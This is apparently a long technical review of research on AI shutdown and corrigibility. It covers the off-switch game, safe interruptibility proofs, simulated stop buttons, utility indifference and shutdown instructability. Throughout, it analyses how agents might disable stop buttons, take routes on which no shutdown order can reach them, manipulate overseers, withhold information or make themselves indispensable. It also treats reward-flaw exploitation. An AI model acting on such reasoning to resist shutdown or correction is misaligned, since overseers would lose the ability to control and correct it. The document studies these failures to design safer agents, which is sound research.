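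The hotel example also shows that learning Alice's answer is different from deferring to it. If answers are misleading 2% of the time, even after Alice says no there is a 15.5% chance that she would like the hotel, and booking is worth about 2.8. An assistant that could hear her answer and still decide for itself would book either way. *The Off-Switch Game* relates waiting to a classic theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. But that theorem applies to an agent that can still choose after it gets the information, and a deferring agent gives up that choice.

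Neth doubts that every agent would value the information. The theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may avoid evidence because the evidence could mislead it. Correct updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should assign some probability to updating incorrectly.

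This undermines the hope of a proof that covers advanced agents in general, but it doesn't contradict the calculations in *The Off-Switch Game*, which already allow a robot to overrule an unreliable human. Neth grants that an agent might defer almost every time, but sees no good reason to expect exceptions to be extremely rare, and a single exception could be irreversible.

In the game, designers make the robot unsure of its goal because they can't write down the right reward function. But if answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior (the probabilities it starts with), and the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down.

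### A wrong model of what people want

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) works out what happens when a programmer gets part of that model wrong. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. An AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the system's code makes it calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

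A faulty system values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human advises. It can learn θ perfectly and still make the wrong choice, because the error is in how it turns θ into value. In 5% of cases the system is faulty and θ is 1. Each of these cases results in a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even with the best possible advice, the average result is about −1.

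Carey then adds a shutdown option after the risky action has begun, and tries several designs:

- If the system decides for itself whether to obey, the faulty version ignores the instruction, because it expects more than 0 from carrying on.
- If the programmers hard-code obedience, the human can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. This earns 1 from a working system and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.
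- If the system can reach the same outcome by a path on which nobody can give the shutdown order, the faulty version takes that path, and the loss returns.
- If the programmers add a large reward for shutting down, the working version shuts down too and produces nothing.

Making shutdown worth as much to a faulty system as carrying on helps only if the system loses something by disabling its shutdown button. If it gains even slightly from doing so, for example by reusing the button's parts, it will disable the button.

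The example shows that the incentive to defer can disappear when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, which is the case the button is for. It doesn't show how often such errors would occur, because the 10% fault rate is an assumption. Carey would rather rely on one small, verified module that enforces shutdown than on the correctness of everything the system believes about human values. The off-switch result still holds for a system whose model is right, or wrong only in ways that the human's choices can correct.

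### An agent with nothing left to learn

*The Off-Switch Game* acknowledges that its model is limited because the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, investigate further, and then decide whether to go ahead.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* builds an objection on this possibility. An agent thinks one of three goals is right and starts to pursue the first. It sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button and infers that the second or third must be right. Suppose a compromise between those two would score 3 under whichever is right, while the programmers, who know the right goal, would score 6 without the agent. If these are its only options, the agent should let them shut it down.

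But the agent could also avoid the shutdown, watch people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. If it is more capable than the programmers, it might score 10. The agent therefore resists shutdown while it is still unsure, because it can foresee that it will learn which goal is right.

Designers might try to make the agent believe that it can't find out which goal is right. The reply on Arbital is that the agent defers only because it believes people act on the right goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal by watching them.

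A defender of the off-switch game has a good answer to part of this. If the right goal was among the three, the agent scores 10 by the programmers' own standard, and shutting it down would have been a mistake. Arbital's entry accepts something close to this, since it says that an agent sure to learn the right goal wouldn't need to be corrigible. It objects that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible goals from which an agent would reliably learn the right one. An agent that starts with the wrong set will eventually behave as though it had a fixed, mistaken goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an account of the dispute between MIRI and Russell's research group, gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips and is unsure only which color people would like.

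The objection depends on the same kind of error as Carey's examples, with the added point that deference may be temporary and a capable planner can act on this in advance. Deference remains reasonable for an agent that has no better way to learn what people want than to let them decide.

Clark (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Veto Variable*. For an agent that treats its goal and its own competence as settled, human oversight is only a risk. An agent has an incentive to preserve oversight if it is truly unsure of its goal, is well calibrated, and has overseers who choose well. Clark describes the number of real systems in the first group as contested.

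### Preferring to continue, and preferring to continue when asked to stop

Thorstad argues that the case for expecting dangerous resistance is incomplete, though he doesn't claim to have designed an agent that defers. His main example is a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating it, but conditional on its owner telling it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it.

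Thorstad reads Thornley's first theorem as a claim about unconditional preferences, meaning those of an agent that compares running with shutdown before anyone has asked for anything. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a human may request a shutdown, and gives two reasons why the request could change the agent's choice.

One reason for this view is that a request to stop is evidence of danger. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 to an agent, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will lead to a catastrophe worth −100,000. The expected loss is only 0.1, so the agent prefers to carry on. Then it receives an urgent request to stop. If people make such requests 90% of the time when a catastrophe is coming and 0.1% of the time otherwise, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 1 in 1,100. The expected loss is now about 90, so the agent prefers to shut down. It can do this while satisfying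 all six of Thornley's conditions, because the request has changed its preference.

The argument holds only if people rarely make urgent requests when nothing is wrong and the agent counts the catastrophe as a loss. If people make such requests 10% of the time when nothing is wrong, a request raises the expected loss only to about 0.9, and the agent carries on. If the agent doesn't count the catastrophe as a loss, a request can lead it to disable the button. An agent that would lose 10 if the button were pressed, and 1 by disabling it, will tolerate a 5% chance of a press. A request that raises this chance to 90% gives it a reason to disable the button immediately.

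The other reason is that an agent may care about the request itself. Thornley's condition requires the agent to be indifferent to button manipulation. Thorstad thinks an agent that respects people's preferences would not meet this condition once they have asked it to stop, because interfering with the button would then mean defying them.

Thornley's defenders could answer that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably care about what people want. Thorstad replies that his dog doesn't always obey him either, "but he will not eat me." Similarly, he argues, an agent that sometimes fails to do what people want is very different from one that causes an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

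That moves the burden of proof to those who expect such resistance. They could cite Carey's faulty system as a small example. It interprets the shutdown instruction correctly but ignores it because of a single sign error, though the example does not show that such errors are likely in practice.

Another gap in Thorstad's argument is that it mostly concerns what an agent does after receiving a shutdown request, while his own definition requires that the agent not try to prevent such requests. A dog that always drops things when told to might still learn to eat them out of earshot. An agent that values requests as evidence has a reason to make sure it can receive them, but an agent that merely dislikes defying them may not.

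Concern for human welfare might not close this gap. Clark argues that an agent with a correctly specified welfare goal has no reason to destroy humanity, but may still have a reason to make people less likely to use their override. If the agent adds up everyone's welfare, manipulating the few people who hold the override barely reduces the total. With ten overseers in a population of a million, even the complete loss of their welfare would reduce it by only 0.001%. This calculation assumes that only those ten people are harmed and that the agent sees no corrective value in oversight. An agent that expects oversight to catch its mistakes would have a reason to protect it.

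### Situations that training didn't cover

Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. He imagines a person who comes across an unattended albino snake and could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. The person has never been in this situation, but the number of bad options hardly affects the chance that they will walk away, because they have learned general things about theft and cruelty. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. In the same way, a system could learn from other cases that it should honor shutdown requests.

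This is a strong objection to reading the theorem's proportions as probabilities, but it doesn't establish which goals training favors. The CoinRun agent also learned a general behavior, running to the end of the level, but it was the wrong one. Thorstad accepts a related concern that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks.

### Catastrophes and ordinary shutdowns

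Thorstad limits his claim to cases in which an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe and somebody asks it to stop. This limit helps his argument against the view that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. An agent may have many goals, and although staying on serves some of them, an existential catastrophe would prevent it from achieving many others. Anyone who predicts that the agent will resist therefore has to say what its goals are and how it weighs them.

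Because of the same limit, his argument does not cover most uses of a stop button. A manager might want to switch off the warehouse robot to free a charging point. The request is not evidence of a catastrophe, and the robot may correctly predict that it would fetch more boxes by staying on. If it values only boxes, it still has its original reason to jam the button. It will comply only if it also cares about the manager's wishes, or if its designers have found some other way to remove that reason.

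## How far the guarantee reaches: neural networks, several agents and planners

If the robot were safely interruptible, the manager who wants to free a charging point wouldn't have to worry about whether it would resist being interrupted. But the proofs that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible depend on conditions, most of which a real warehouse doesn't meet.

### What the proofs assume

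The proofs for the two algorithms assume a finite, fully observable world in which the agent can get from any state to any other and updates every table entry infinitely often. A robot that tracks its own position and those of 20 boxes, on a floor divided into 1,000 squares, has about 10⁶³ states. It would rarely return to the same state, so most entries would keep their starting values.

If the robot can drive off the loading dock and nobody lifts it back, it stops updating its entries for the warehouse floor, including the wrong ones. Permanent shutdown has the same effect, although this is an inference, since Orseau and Armstrong write about temporary interruptions. In their scheme, a random draw at each step decides whether the agent obeys the button, so it always gets another chance to learn, which an agent switched off for good does not. The convergence proofs therefore cover pauses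 and takeovers, but they cover a shutdown only if somebody restarts the agent and lets it keep learning.

The learning rate also has to shrink at the right speed. For each entry, the rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n at the *n*th update meets both conditions. If the rates shrink too quickly, the entry can stop short of its true value, and if they stay fixed, it keeps fluctuating with each random reward. Yet Orseau and Armstrong care most about agents that keep learning as the world changes. At a rate of 1/n, the 10,000th update closes only 0.01% of the gap between the old estimate and the new one, so the robot would barely react if somebody rearranged the shelves. A fixed rate would let it adapt, but the proofs don't cover fixed rates or changing worlds.

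The button must also be imperfect at first and become fully reliable only in the limit. When it worked every time from the start, even the Q-learner in the two-state environment learned to avoid interruptions, because it never observed the rewards it would have received without them.

Finally, the guarantee requires the interruption to override the agent's action. In an informal experiment, Richard Möhn trained Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a variant of Sarsa that spreads each update over earlier steps, to balance a pole on a moving cart. He ended the episode whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 to the right of the centre, so the interruption was a state transition rather than an action override. With interruptions, the average position of the Sarsa(λ) cart shifted from 0.06 to 0.12 left of the centre, and that of the Q-learning cart from 0.07 to 0.16. Q-learning is off-policy, but this gave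 it no visible protection. The evidence is weak, because Möhn's earlier runs had produced quite different numbers each time, and he says he ended up with more questions than answers.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which computes each value from a description of the state. The network uses the same weights for many states, so an update in one state changes its estimates for others. Interruptions affect how often the agent updates its estimate for each state. In a table, this doesn't change the value each entry converges to, but with shared weights it can.

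Suppose a very simple estimator must express every value as one number for the robot's location plus one for its action. The true value of working is 20 outside and 13 inside, and that of standing still is 0 outside and 5 inside. No choice of numbers fits all four values. If the four cases are equally common in the data, the least-squares fit values working at 17 outside and 16 inside, so the robot goes out. Now suppose the overseer freezes the robot outside so often that standing still outside becomes nine times as common as each of the other cases. The fit then values working at about 16.1 outside and 16.9 inside, so the robot stays in, although the true values haven't changed.

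A large network could represent all four values exactly, so this example exaggerates the danger. But El Mhamdi and colleagues similarly worry that a network may overfit the states that interruptions push the agent into. They left networks to future work and suggested training more often on experiences that come long after the last interruption.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* tested two deep learners, Rainbow and A2C, in the Off-Switch grid. Both used a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units and trained for a million steps. Only A2C learned to disable the interruptions.

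The difference arises because Rainbow and A2C calculate the return from a move differently. Rainbow used the Q-learning update with the executed action, which keeps interruptions out of its estimates. A2C added the rewards from five consecutive steps to its critic's estimate of later reward. The critic, the part of the network that predicts returns, had learned from episodes in which the overseer stopped the robot, so its estimates for the corridor were low.

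Rainbow's result agrees with the theory, even though the proofs don't cover neural networks. But the test was easy in some respects. The overseer let the robot through on half of its visits, so Rainbow had plenty of data on what happens without an interruption. The definition also requires the interruption rate to rise towards 1, which it never did in this test. The researchers also ran each agent 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C was unstable.

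The robot also faced the same corridor throughout. In another environment from the same paper, a bridge over lava shifted by one cell after training, and both learners did very badly. Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5, and some agents ran straight into the lava. A network that has learned to ignore interruptions in one corridor may therefore behave differently in another, although the Off-Switch test didn't measure this.

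### Why policy-gradient training falls outside the proofs

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly, making an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses methods of this family, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation). In its basic form, the method changes the policy in proportion to this sum over the steps of an episode:

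Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × (Gₜ − b(sₜ))

The gradient term is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Gₜ is the return the agent collected from step *t* onwards, and b(sₜ) is the return it expected from that state.

*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) analyzes how an override affects this kind of update. When a fixed intervention policy takes over, its action doesn't depend on the agent's weights, so the gradient term for that step is zero and the agent learns only from the steps it controlled. The agent may therefore remain unreliable in states that often trigger an intervention.

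The mask leaves most of the interruption bias in place. This is an inference from the formula. The mask removes the term for a forced step, but the reward lost during that step still counts in Gₜ for every earlier step. In the two-state environment, suppose the overseer interrupts every visit to s₂. Taking *a* in s₁ then returns at most 1.5, while taking *b* forever returns 1.8. Because the agent chooses its own action in s₁, the update applies in full there and pushes the agent towards *b*, away from the overseer.

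Q-learning and Safe Sarsa avoid this because they replace the next action with one the agent would have chosen. A plain policy gradient has no such term to change, since it uses the return the agent actually collected. A possible fix is to train a critic that values each action separately, update it as in Safe Sarsa, and let the policy learn only from the critic. The 2016 proofs don't cover that combination, and the critic would still have to be accurate in states where the agent rarely acts freely.

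The guarantee is also harder to apply to language models, because an agent built on one usually encounters a stop instruction as text in its input or as a tool that no longer responds. Both are part of the environment it learns about, so even a learning rule designed to ignore overrides would take them into account.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods could be made safely interruptible. An experiment by Langlois and Everitt gives a reason to doubt it. In the experiment, a supervisor tests the agent in a simulation. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality with a policy that would exploit the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor ends the episode with a reward of −3. A tenth of the time, the agent ends up in the place it didn't choose.

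Q-learning and Safe Sarsa chose reality and exploited the flaw wherever they could, for an average of 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. The evolution strategy did the task as intended in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, for an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7. Doing the task as intended throughout would have earned 1.8. All 100 runs of each algorithm ended this way. Langlois and Everitt consider the two lower-scoring algorithms arguably preferable, because they make the faulty reward obvious to the overseer.

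### Giving control back to the agent

The proofs also assume that the agent sees the full state, and drones usually don't. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) train a simulated drone with PPO to reach its destination through moving traffic. Its sensors have a limited range and sometimes drop out, so its network keeps a memory of earlier observations. A pilot or safety system can temporarily take over the steering, and the network keeps updating its memory while they do.

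Interruptions left less usable information about the task in the drone's memory and made collisions more likely after the drone regained control. The remedy was to tell the network whether somebody had replaced its last action and which action it had proposed. The best of three designs that used this information had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than an ordinary network with memory, and it performed no worse when nobody interrupted.

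Conrad and colleagues masked the policy update on interrupted steps, as in the derivation above, but the critic still learned from the rewards during the interruption. The argument about the two-state environment implies that this could teach a drone to avoid places where pilots tend to take over. But the interruptions in training began at random times, so there was no such place to avoid. The experiment therefore measures how well the drone recovers from an interruption, not whether it would learn to prevent one.

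Its remedy also conflicts somewhat with the 2016 approach. Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions out of the agent's estimates, but the drone flies more safely because it has information about them. The same information might help a more capable agent predict who will interrupt it and when, though the experiment gave no sign that the drone did this.

Some robotics researchers train robots to avoid interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, which treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. RLIF learns off-policy, as Q-learning does, but it still teaches the robot to avoid being stopped because the penalty is part of the reward. This penalty makes sense if people step in only when the robot makes a mistake. In a landing task in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), the intervention rule was triggered even by some of the expert's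 own behaviour, and the learner responded by approaching the landing area more slowly than the expert had. Slowing down is harmless, but a robot that could avoid interventions by blocking the supervisor's view would earn the same reward for doing so.

### When one agent's interruption teaches another

A learner can also pick up a bias from another agent's interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in front and Bob behind. The cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close together. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car, which nobody has ever interrupted, therefore learns to tailgate, because the time saved outweighs the small penalty. When Adam then needs to slow down for snow, he can't do so safely,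 even though his override still works.

The 2016 definition doesn't carry over to this case, because it compares a learner with the best policy. The best policy for Bob's car depends on what Adam's car does, and two learners that keep adapting to each other may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility, which concerns each update and has two conditions:

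1. There is an interruption schedule θ that rises to 1 and still lets the agents try every action in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the agents' current tables, the state and the actions, the probability of any particular update doesn't depend on θ.

They prove that joint-action learners meet both conditions if the learners explore enough and use a suitable update, such as Q-learning's. A joint-action learner sees what every agent did and keeps a value for each combination of actions. When Adam brakes, Bob's car records "Adam's car braked, mine kept going" and the result. As with a single Q-learner, the update doesn't depend on who chose the action, so it doesn't depend on θ.

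The guarantee requires a lot of memory, because the number of combinations of actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With ten cars and four actions each, a car needs about a million entries per state, compared with four if it recorded only its own actions. The guarantee also covers only the learned values. If a car chooses its action by predicting what the other cars will do, interruptions can affect that prediction. If the agents could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, interruptions may still make one of them more likely.

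The guarantee fails for independent learners, which record only their own actions, even in a game with a single state. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive a reward of 1 if their choices match. The second agent currently prefers 1 but picks at random a fifth of the time, so it plays 0 on 10% of steps. If an overseer forces it to play 1 with probability 0.9, it plays 0 on only 1% of steps. The first agent is then rarely rewarded for playing 0. Because it doesn't record its partner's actions, it can't attribute the change to the interruption, and it lowers its value for 0.

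The fix is to signal every agent when any agent is interrupted, and to have them all discard that step. This avoids the bias that came from deleting interrupted episodes in the earlier two-branch example, because here an interruption depends on the state before anyone acts, not on the action's outcome. The second agent again plays 0 on 10% of the remaining steps, and the first agent learns the right value. But if the overseer interrupts each agent independently with probability 0.9, only 1% of the steps remain, and that share shrinks as the button becomes more reliable.

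Exploration also gets harder with more agents. In the worst case the proof allows, the agents try something new only when all of them explore at once and none is interrupted. Under the logarithmic schedule, with both constants at 1, this happens after the first million steps about once in 190 steps for a single agent, once in 36,000 for two, and once in 7 million for three.

### Letting the robot carry on in a simulation

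Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, change what the robot perceives and keep its learning rule the same. When someone presses the stop button, the robot's sensors receive data from a simulation and its commands go to a simulated body, while a person steers the real one. The robot keeps working and collecting reward in the simulation, so it sees no loss of reward that it could learn to prevent.

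They tested this with Q-learning on a small grid. Over 1,000 steps, the robot earned a reward of 10 for each step in a work cell and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes pressed the button, which moved the robot away from its work.

| Set-up | Return the robot recorded | Did it disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the button | 9,967 | No |
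| Interruptions begin after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training, ordinary button | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions during training, simulation | 9,967 | No |
| The same, but with an abrupt return to reality | 9,758 | No |

With the ordinary button, the robot gave up 22 points to avoid losing more than 4,000. Q-learning is off-policy, but the robot still did this because the person moved the robot itself, which is a state transition. With the simulation, the robot recorded the maximum return even though its real body spent 263 steps away from the work cell.

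Returning to reality is the difficult part. In the simulation the robot is still at work, but the person may have left its body at the other end of the grid, and it would lose reward on the way back. So Riedl and Harrison make a copy of the robot that can't learn, and the copy drives the body back while the original stays in the simulation. The original takes over once the copy reaches a state with the highest reward the robot has ever seen. Without this step the robot recorded a reward of only 9,758, so it would have earned more by disabling the button, though it didn't learn this during training. In a variant with the button in a different place and no penalty outside the work cell, it did learn this and always disabled the button, which the full procedure prevented.

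The simulation has to be about as rewarding as reality. If work is harder there, the robot may learn to avoid the button, and if work is easier, it may learn to press it. Matching the rewards was simple on a grid, but Riedl and Harrison call for tests in worlds that look more realistic. They have no proof that a Q-learner can never learn to disable their button. They also assume that the robot can't observe or alter the circuits that switch it to the simulation, and say that no guarantee is possible otherwise.

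### The theorem about an ideal planner

For their result about an idealised planner, Orseau and Armstrong chose one by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that explores deliberately. It is related to AIXI, the obvious candidate, which Hutter defined. AIXI considers every computable environment, updates its beliefs as it observes the world, and picks the action with the best predicted result. No computer could run it. Orseau and Armstrong didn't use AIXI because it can fail to reach optimal behaviour if its starting beliefs are bad, since it may never explore enough to correct them.

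This planner has a list of all computable deterministic environments, meaning those in which the same history and action always lead to the same observation. It removes each one that contradicts its observations and follows the best policy for the first that remains. It occasionally acts at random for a while instead.

In the original design, such a burst of random actions starts at step *t* with probability 1/t and lasts about log(t) steps, which gives about 14 bursts in the first million steps. Interruptions would spoil many of them, so the button's failure rate could fall only as 1/log(log(t)) and would still be 38% after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong raised the probability of a burst to roughly 1/(2√t), which gives about 1,000 bursts in a million steps and takes up a little over 1% of the planner's time. With that change, the failure rate can fall as 1/log(t + 1), to about 7%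 after a million steps. They also stopped the planner from changing its model between bursts, to simplify the proof.

In the first part of the proof, Orseau and Armstrong show that the planner eventually stops switching models, because only finitely many environments come before the true one on the list and no observation ever contradicts the true one. The planner can't settle on a wrong model whose best policy keeps losing a significant amount of reward. Some sequence of actions would expose the error within a fixed number of steps, and the planner will sooner or later carry out such a sequence by chance without interruption. In the second part, they show that bursts become rare enough for the planner to follow its chosen policy almost all the time.

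Because the planner never stops exploring, it meets only the weaker, averaged version of safe interruptibility, which allows infinitely many lapses if they become rarer. The definition measures lost reward, not whether the button still works, so a planner that jammed its button at steps 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 and so on would still pass if it lost only a little reward each time.

The waiting times are also much too long to be practical. Suppose exposing a wrong model takes one particular sequence of ten actions, with four options at each step, and the overseer interrupts whenever possible. After a million steps, a burst has less than a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of completing that sequence.

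### What the planner knows about its own switch

Orseau and Armstrong offer the theorem as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. The counterexample works because the override is part of the agent rather than the environment. The planner's model takes the planner's actions as given and predicts only their consequences, so an override appears in its history as its own decision. When the planner compares plans, it assumes that it will carry out whichever one it picks, so preventing an override adds no value to any plan.

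The theorem covers every deterministic computable environment, including some that contain a robot's stop button, its wiring and its manager. The 2016 paper doesn't work through such a case, so the rest of this argument is inference from the paper's definitions.

Like the Q-learner, the planner expects to gain nothing by jamming the button, even if it can see the button. The person and the button are already part of the environment, and the planner can learn to predict every press. But even if it predicts that the manager will press the button at two o'clock, its model does not represent the fact that somebody else will choose its actions after that.

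The robot's hardware is a more serious problem. Suppose the stop circuit cuts power to the wheels after the planner has chosen and recorded "carry a box". In the recorded history, carrying a box after a press then achieves nothing. Any model that fits this history must include the press as a cause of lost boxes, which gives the planner a reason to jam the button. Designers could record the action the robot actually performed, as *AI Safety Gridworlds* did for Rainbow. But a robot with no power performs and records nothing. When power returns, its clock is an hour ahead and it has no new boxes, so the press again appears to reduce reward. Designers would have to hide the missing hour from the planner, perhaps with a simulation of the kind that Riedl and Harrison use.

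The theorem doesn't cover a planner that could study itself completely. The planner in the theorem considers only computable environments, and it is not computable itself, so none of those environments can contain a working copy of it.

Suppose the robot reads a message from the manager: "At two I'll take over the controls and drive you to the charger." The theorem's planner can use the message to predict what the manager will do, but it can't conclude that it will no longer be choosing its own actions, so it goes on planning to fetch boxes after two. The result still holds, but only because the planner can't draw a conclusion that a person would draw immediately. Arbital's objection to Q-learning as a kind of blindness therefore applies to this agent too, even though it plans ahead and can learn any environment on its list.

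A planner that also predicted its own future behaviour would understand the message. It would expect to spend the afternoon at the charger, and compare that with an afternoon of fetching boxes with the button jammed. It would also earn more reward than a planner that did not understand. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which uses causal diagrams to identify agents and what they respond to, notes that when others can override an agent's decisions, ignoring knowledge of how they do so is usually suboptimal. Developers who select agents for the reward they actually collect will therefore tend to favour the planner that understands the message.

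The theorem refutes the claim that every highly capable reward-maximising agent must resist interruption. But Orseau and Armstrong's concern is that such an agent *may* resist, and one example of an agent that doesn't can't rule that out. The agent in the example also has an unusual gap in its knowledge, which designers would have to preserve while the agent learns everything else.

Recent guidance for developers doesn't rely on such a gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts an agent as interruptible only if it can't tamper with the mechanisms for stopping it. It advises developers to build overrides that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges. An agent may know all about such an override and want to disable it, so the protection depends on whether the agent can reach the mechanism.

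## Whether the proposed repairs for planning agents work

Many researchers would rather change a planner's goal so that it has no reason to seek out the stop mechanism than rely on keeping the mechanism out of its reach. This is fairly easy in a toy calculation, and several methods do it. It is harder to give the planner a reason to keep the mechanism working, and harder still to do so in an agent that people can train and would want to use.

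### Compensating the agent for a press

Utility indifference adds a term to the agent's utility in every future where somebody presses the button. In the earlier calculation, continuing was worth 10, shutdown was worth 0 and the chance of a press was even, so disabling the button won by 9 to 5. The designers now set the term to the difference between continuing and shutting down, which is 10 − 0 = 10. Leaving the button alone is then worth

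0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10

Disabling it is still worth 9, so the motive is gone. The same thing happens with other numbers. If V is the value of continuing, S the value of shutdown and p the chance of a press, leaving the button alone is worth

p × (S + (V − S)) + (1 − p) × V = V

The chance of a press no longer affects the agent's expected payoff, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. A fixed payoff for shutdown failed whenever the robot's prospects changed, and the compensating term avoids this because it changes with them. If the robot discovers that it could fetch 20 boxes, leaving the button alone is worth 20 and disabling it is worth 19. If a wheel breaks and the robot can expect to fetch only 2 boxes, leaving the button alone is worth 2, and giving up 1 box to provoke a press is worth 1.

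Whether the compensation term works depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a lorry comes on half of all afternoons, and the robot fetches 10 boxes when it comes and 2 when it doesn't, for an average of 6. The robot could give up one box to wire the stop button to a sensor at the loading bay, so that the button goes off exactly when no lorry arrives. It would then fetch 9 boxes on every afternoon without a press. If the designers calculate the compensation from the average afternoon without a press, the robot is also credited with 9 whenever the button goes off. It therefore gets 9 on every afternoon if it wires the button, compared with an average of 6 if it leaves the button alone, so it arranges to be switched off when no lorry comes.

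A variant called causal indifference closes that gap. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, credit it to Taylor and explain that it scores a plan under a causal intervention on the instruction. In the lorry example, the designers would score each plan by how many boxes the robot would fetch if they held the button unpressed whatever the lorry did. With the wiring, the robot would fetch 9 boxes on good afternoons and 1 on bad ones, an average of 5. Without the wiring, it would average 6, so it leaves the button alone.

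Carey and Everitt treat safe interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference for agents that act over many steps. The 2016 learner gets a similar result without compensation, because the forced action never enters its estimate of future reward.

### What an indifferent agent neglects

A robot with utility indifference has no reason to mend a frayed cable to its stop button. If mending the cable takes as long as fetching half a box, the robot values the afternoon at 10 if it leaves the cable alone and at 9.5 if it mends it. Soares and colleagues knew of this weakness in 2015. According to Carey and Everitt's summary, an agent with utility indifference may have no incentive to preserve equipment that only matters during shutdown, to ensure it receives the correct instruction, or to avoid building subagents that resist correction.

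Their own paper asks what an agent would have to do for a person to be in control of it. They use a model with two decisions by the agent. The agent acts, the human either asks for shutdown or doesn't, and the agent then decides whether to comply. U is the value of the result to the human, with 0 as a neutral level. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the human asks for shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1, along with any subagents it has made.
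- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information the human has, carrying on is expected to be worse than stopping.
- **Caution:** stopping the agent would leave the human with an expected value of at least 0.

The conditions imply that, on average, the human benefits or at least doesn't lose. Suppose the robot's work is worth 6 to its manager on half of all afternoons and −10 on the others, when it damages the stock. Shutdown is worth 0. If the manager can't tell the afternoons apart and lets the robot run, the average is −2. If the manager can tell them apart and the robot obeys, the average is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. The general proof is similar. The human asks the agent to stop whenever stopping is better, and the agent obeys. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The average therefore can't fall below the value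 of stopping, which is at least 0 because the agent is cautious.

The indifferent robot could fail two of these conditions without touching the button. Telling the manager about the damaged stock takes time and earns no boxes, so the robot keeps quiet. It might also lean its arm against an unstable shelf to save a trip, so that switching it off would bring the shelf down. The compensating term covers the robot's loss from a shutdown but not the manager's. Carey and Everitt included the caution condition to prevent the second behavior, because an agent can avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Causal indifference does better here than utility indifference, since it gives the agent an incentive to be ready to follow a shutdown instruction and to avoid building incorrigible subagents. However, it gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly.

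Shutdown instructability also has gaps: it requires constant supervision, and it permits manipulation that the agent offsets with enough good. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. But shutdown instructability describes the agent's behavior rather than its intentions, so people can test for it without looking inside the agent. Carey and Everitt concluded in 2023 that nobody had yet devised an algorithm that gives a system an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

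### Planning as if the button did nothing

Designers can also remove the motive by editing the model the planner uses to choose its actions. Koen Holtman developed designs of this kind between 2019 and 2021. If a press has no effect in the edited model, the planner expects 10 boxes if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it jams the button, whatever the real chance of a press. This method needs no compensating term, but it is closely related to the method that uses one, and Carey and Everitt list Holtman's 2020 paper under utility indifference.

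This is the planner's equivalent of Q-learning with an action override, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses. The robot doesn't fight the overseer, but it also doesn't prepare for a stop or avoid damaging the button's cable unless the designers give it a separate reason to.

However, the planner could keep an accurate model for answering questions and use the edited one only for choosing actions. That would partly answer Arbital's complaint that Q-learning's indifference is a kind of blindness, since the planner could tell its manager when the next press is likely to come but would give that knowledge no weight in its choices.

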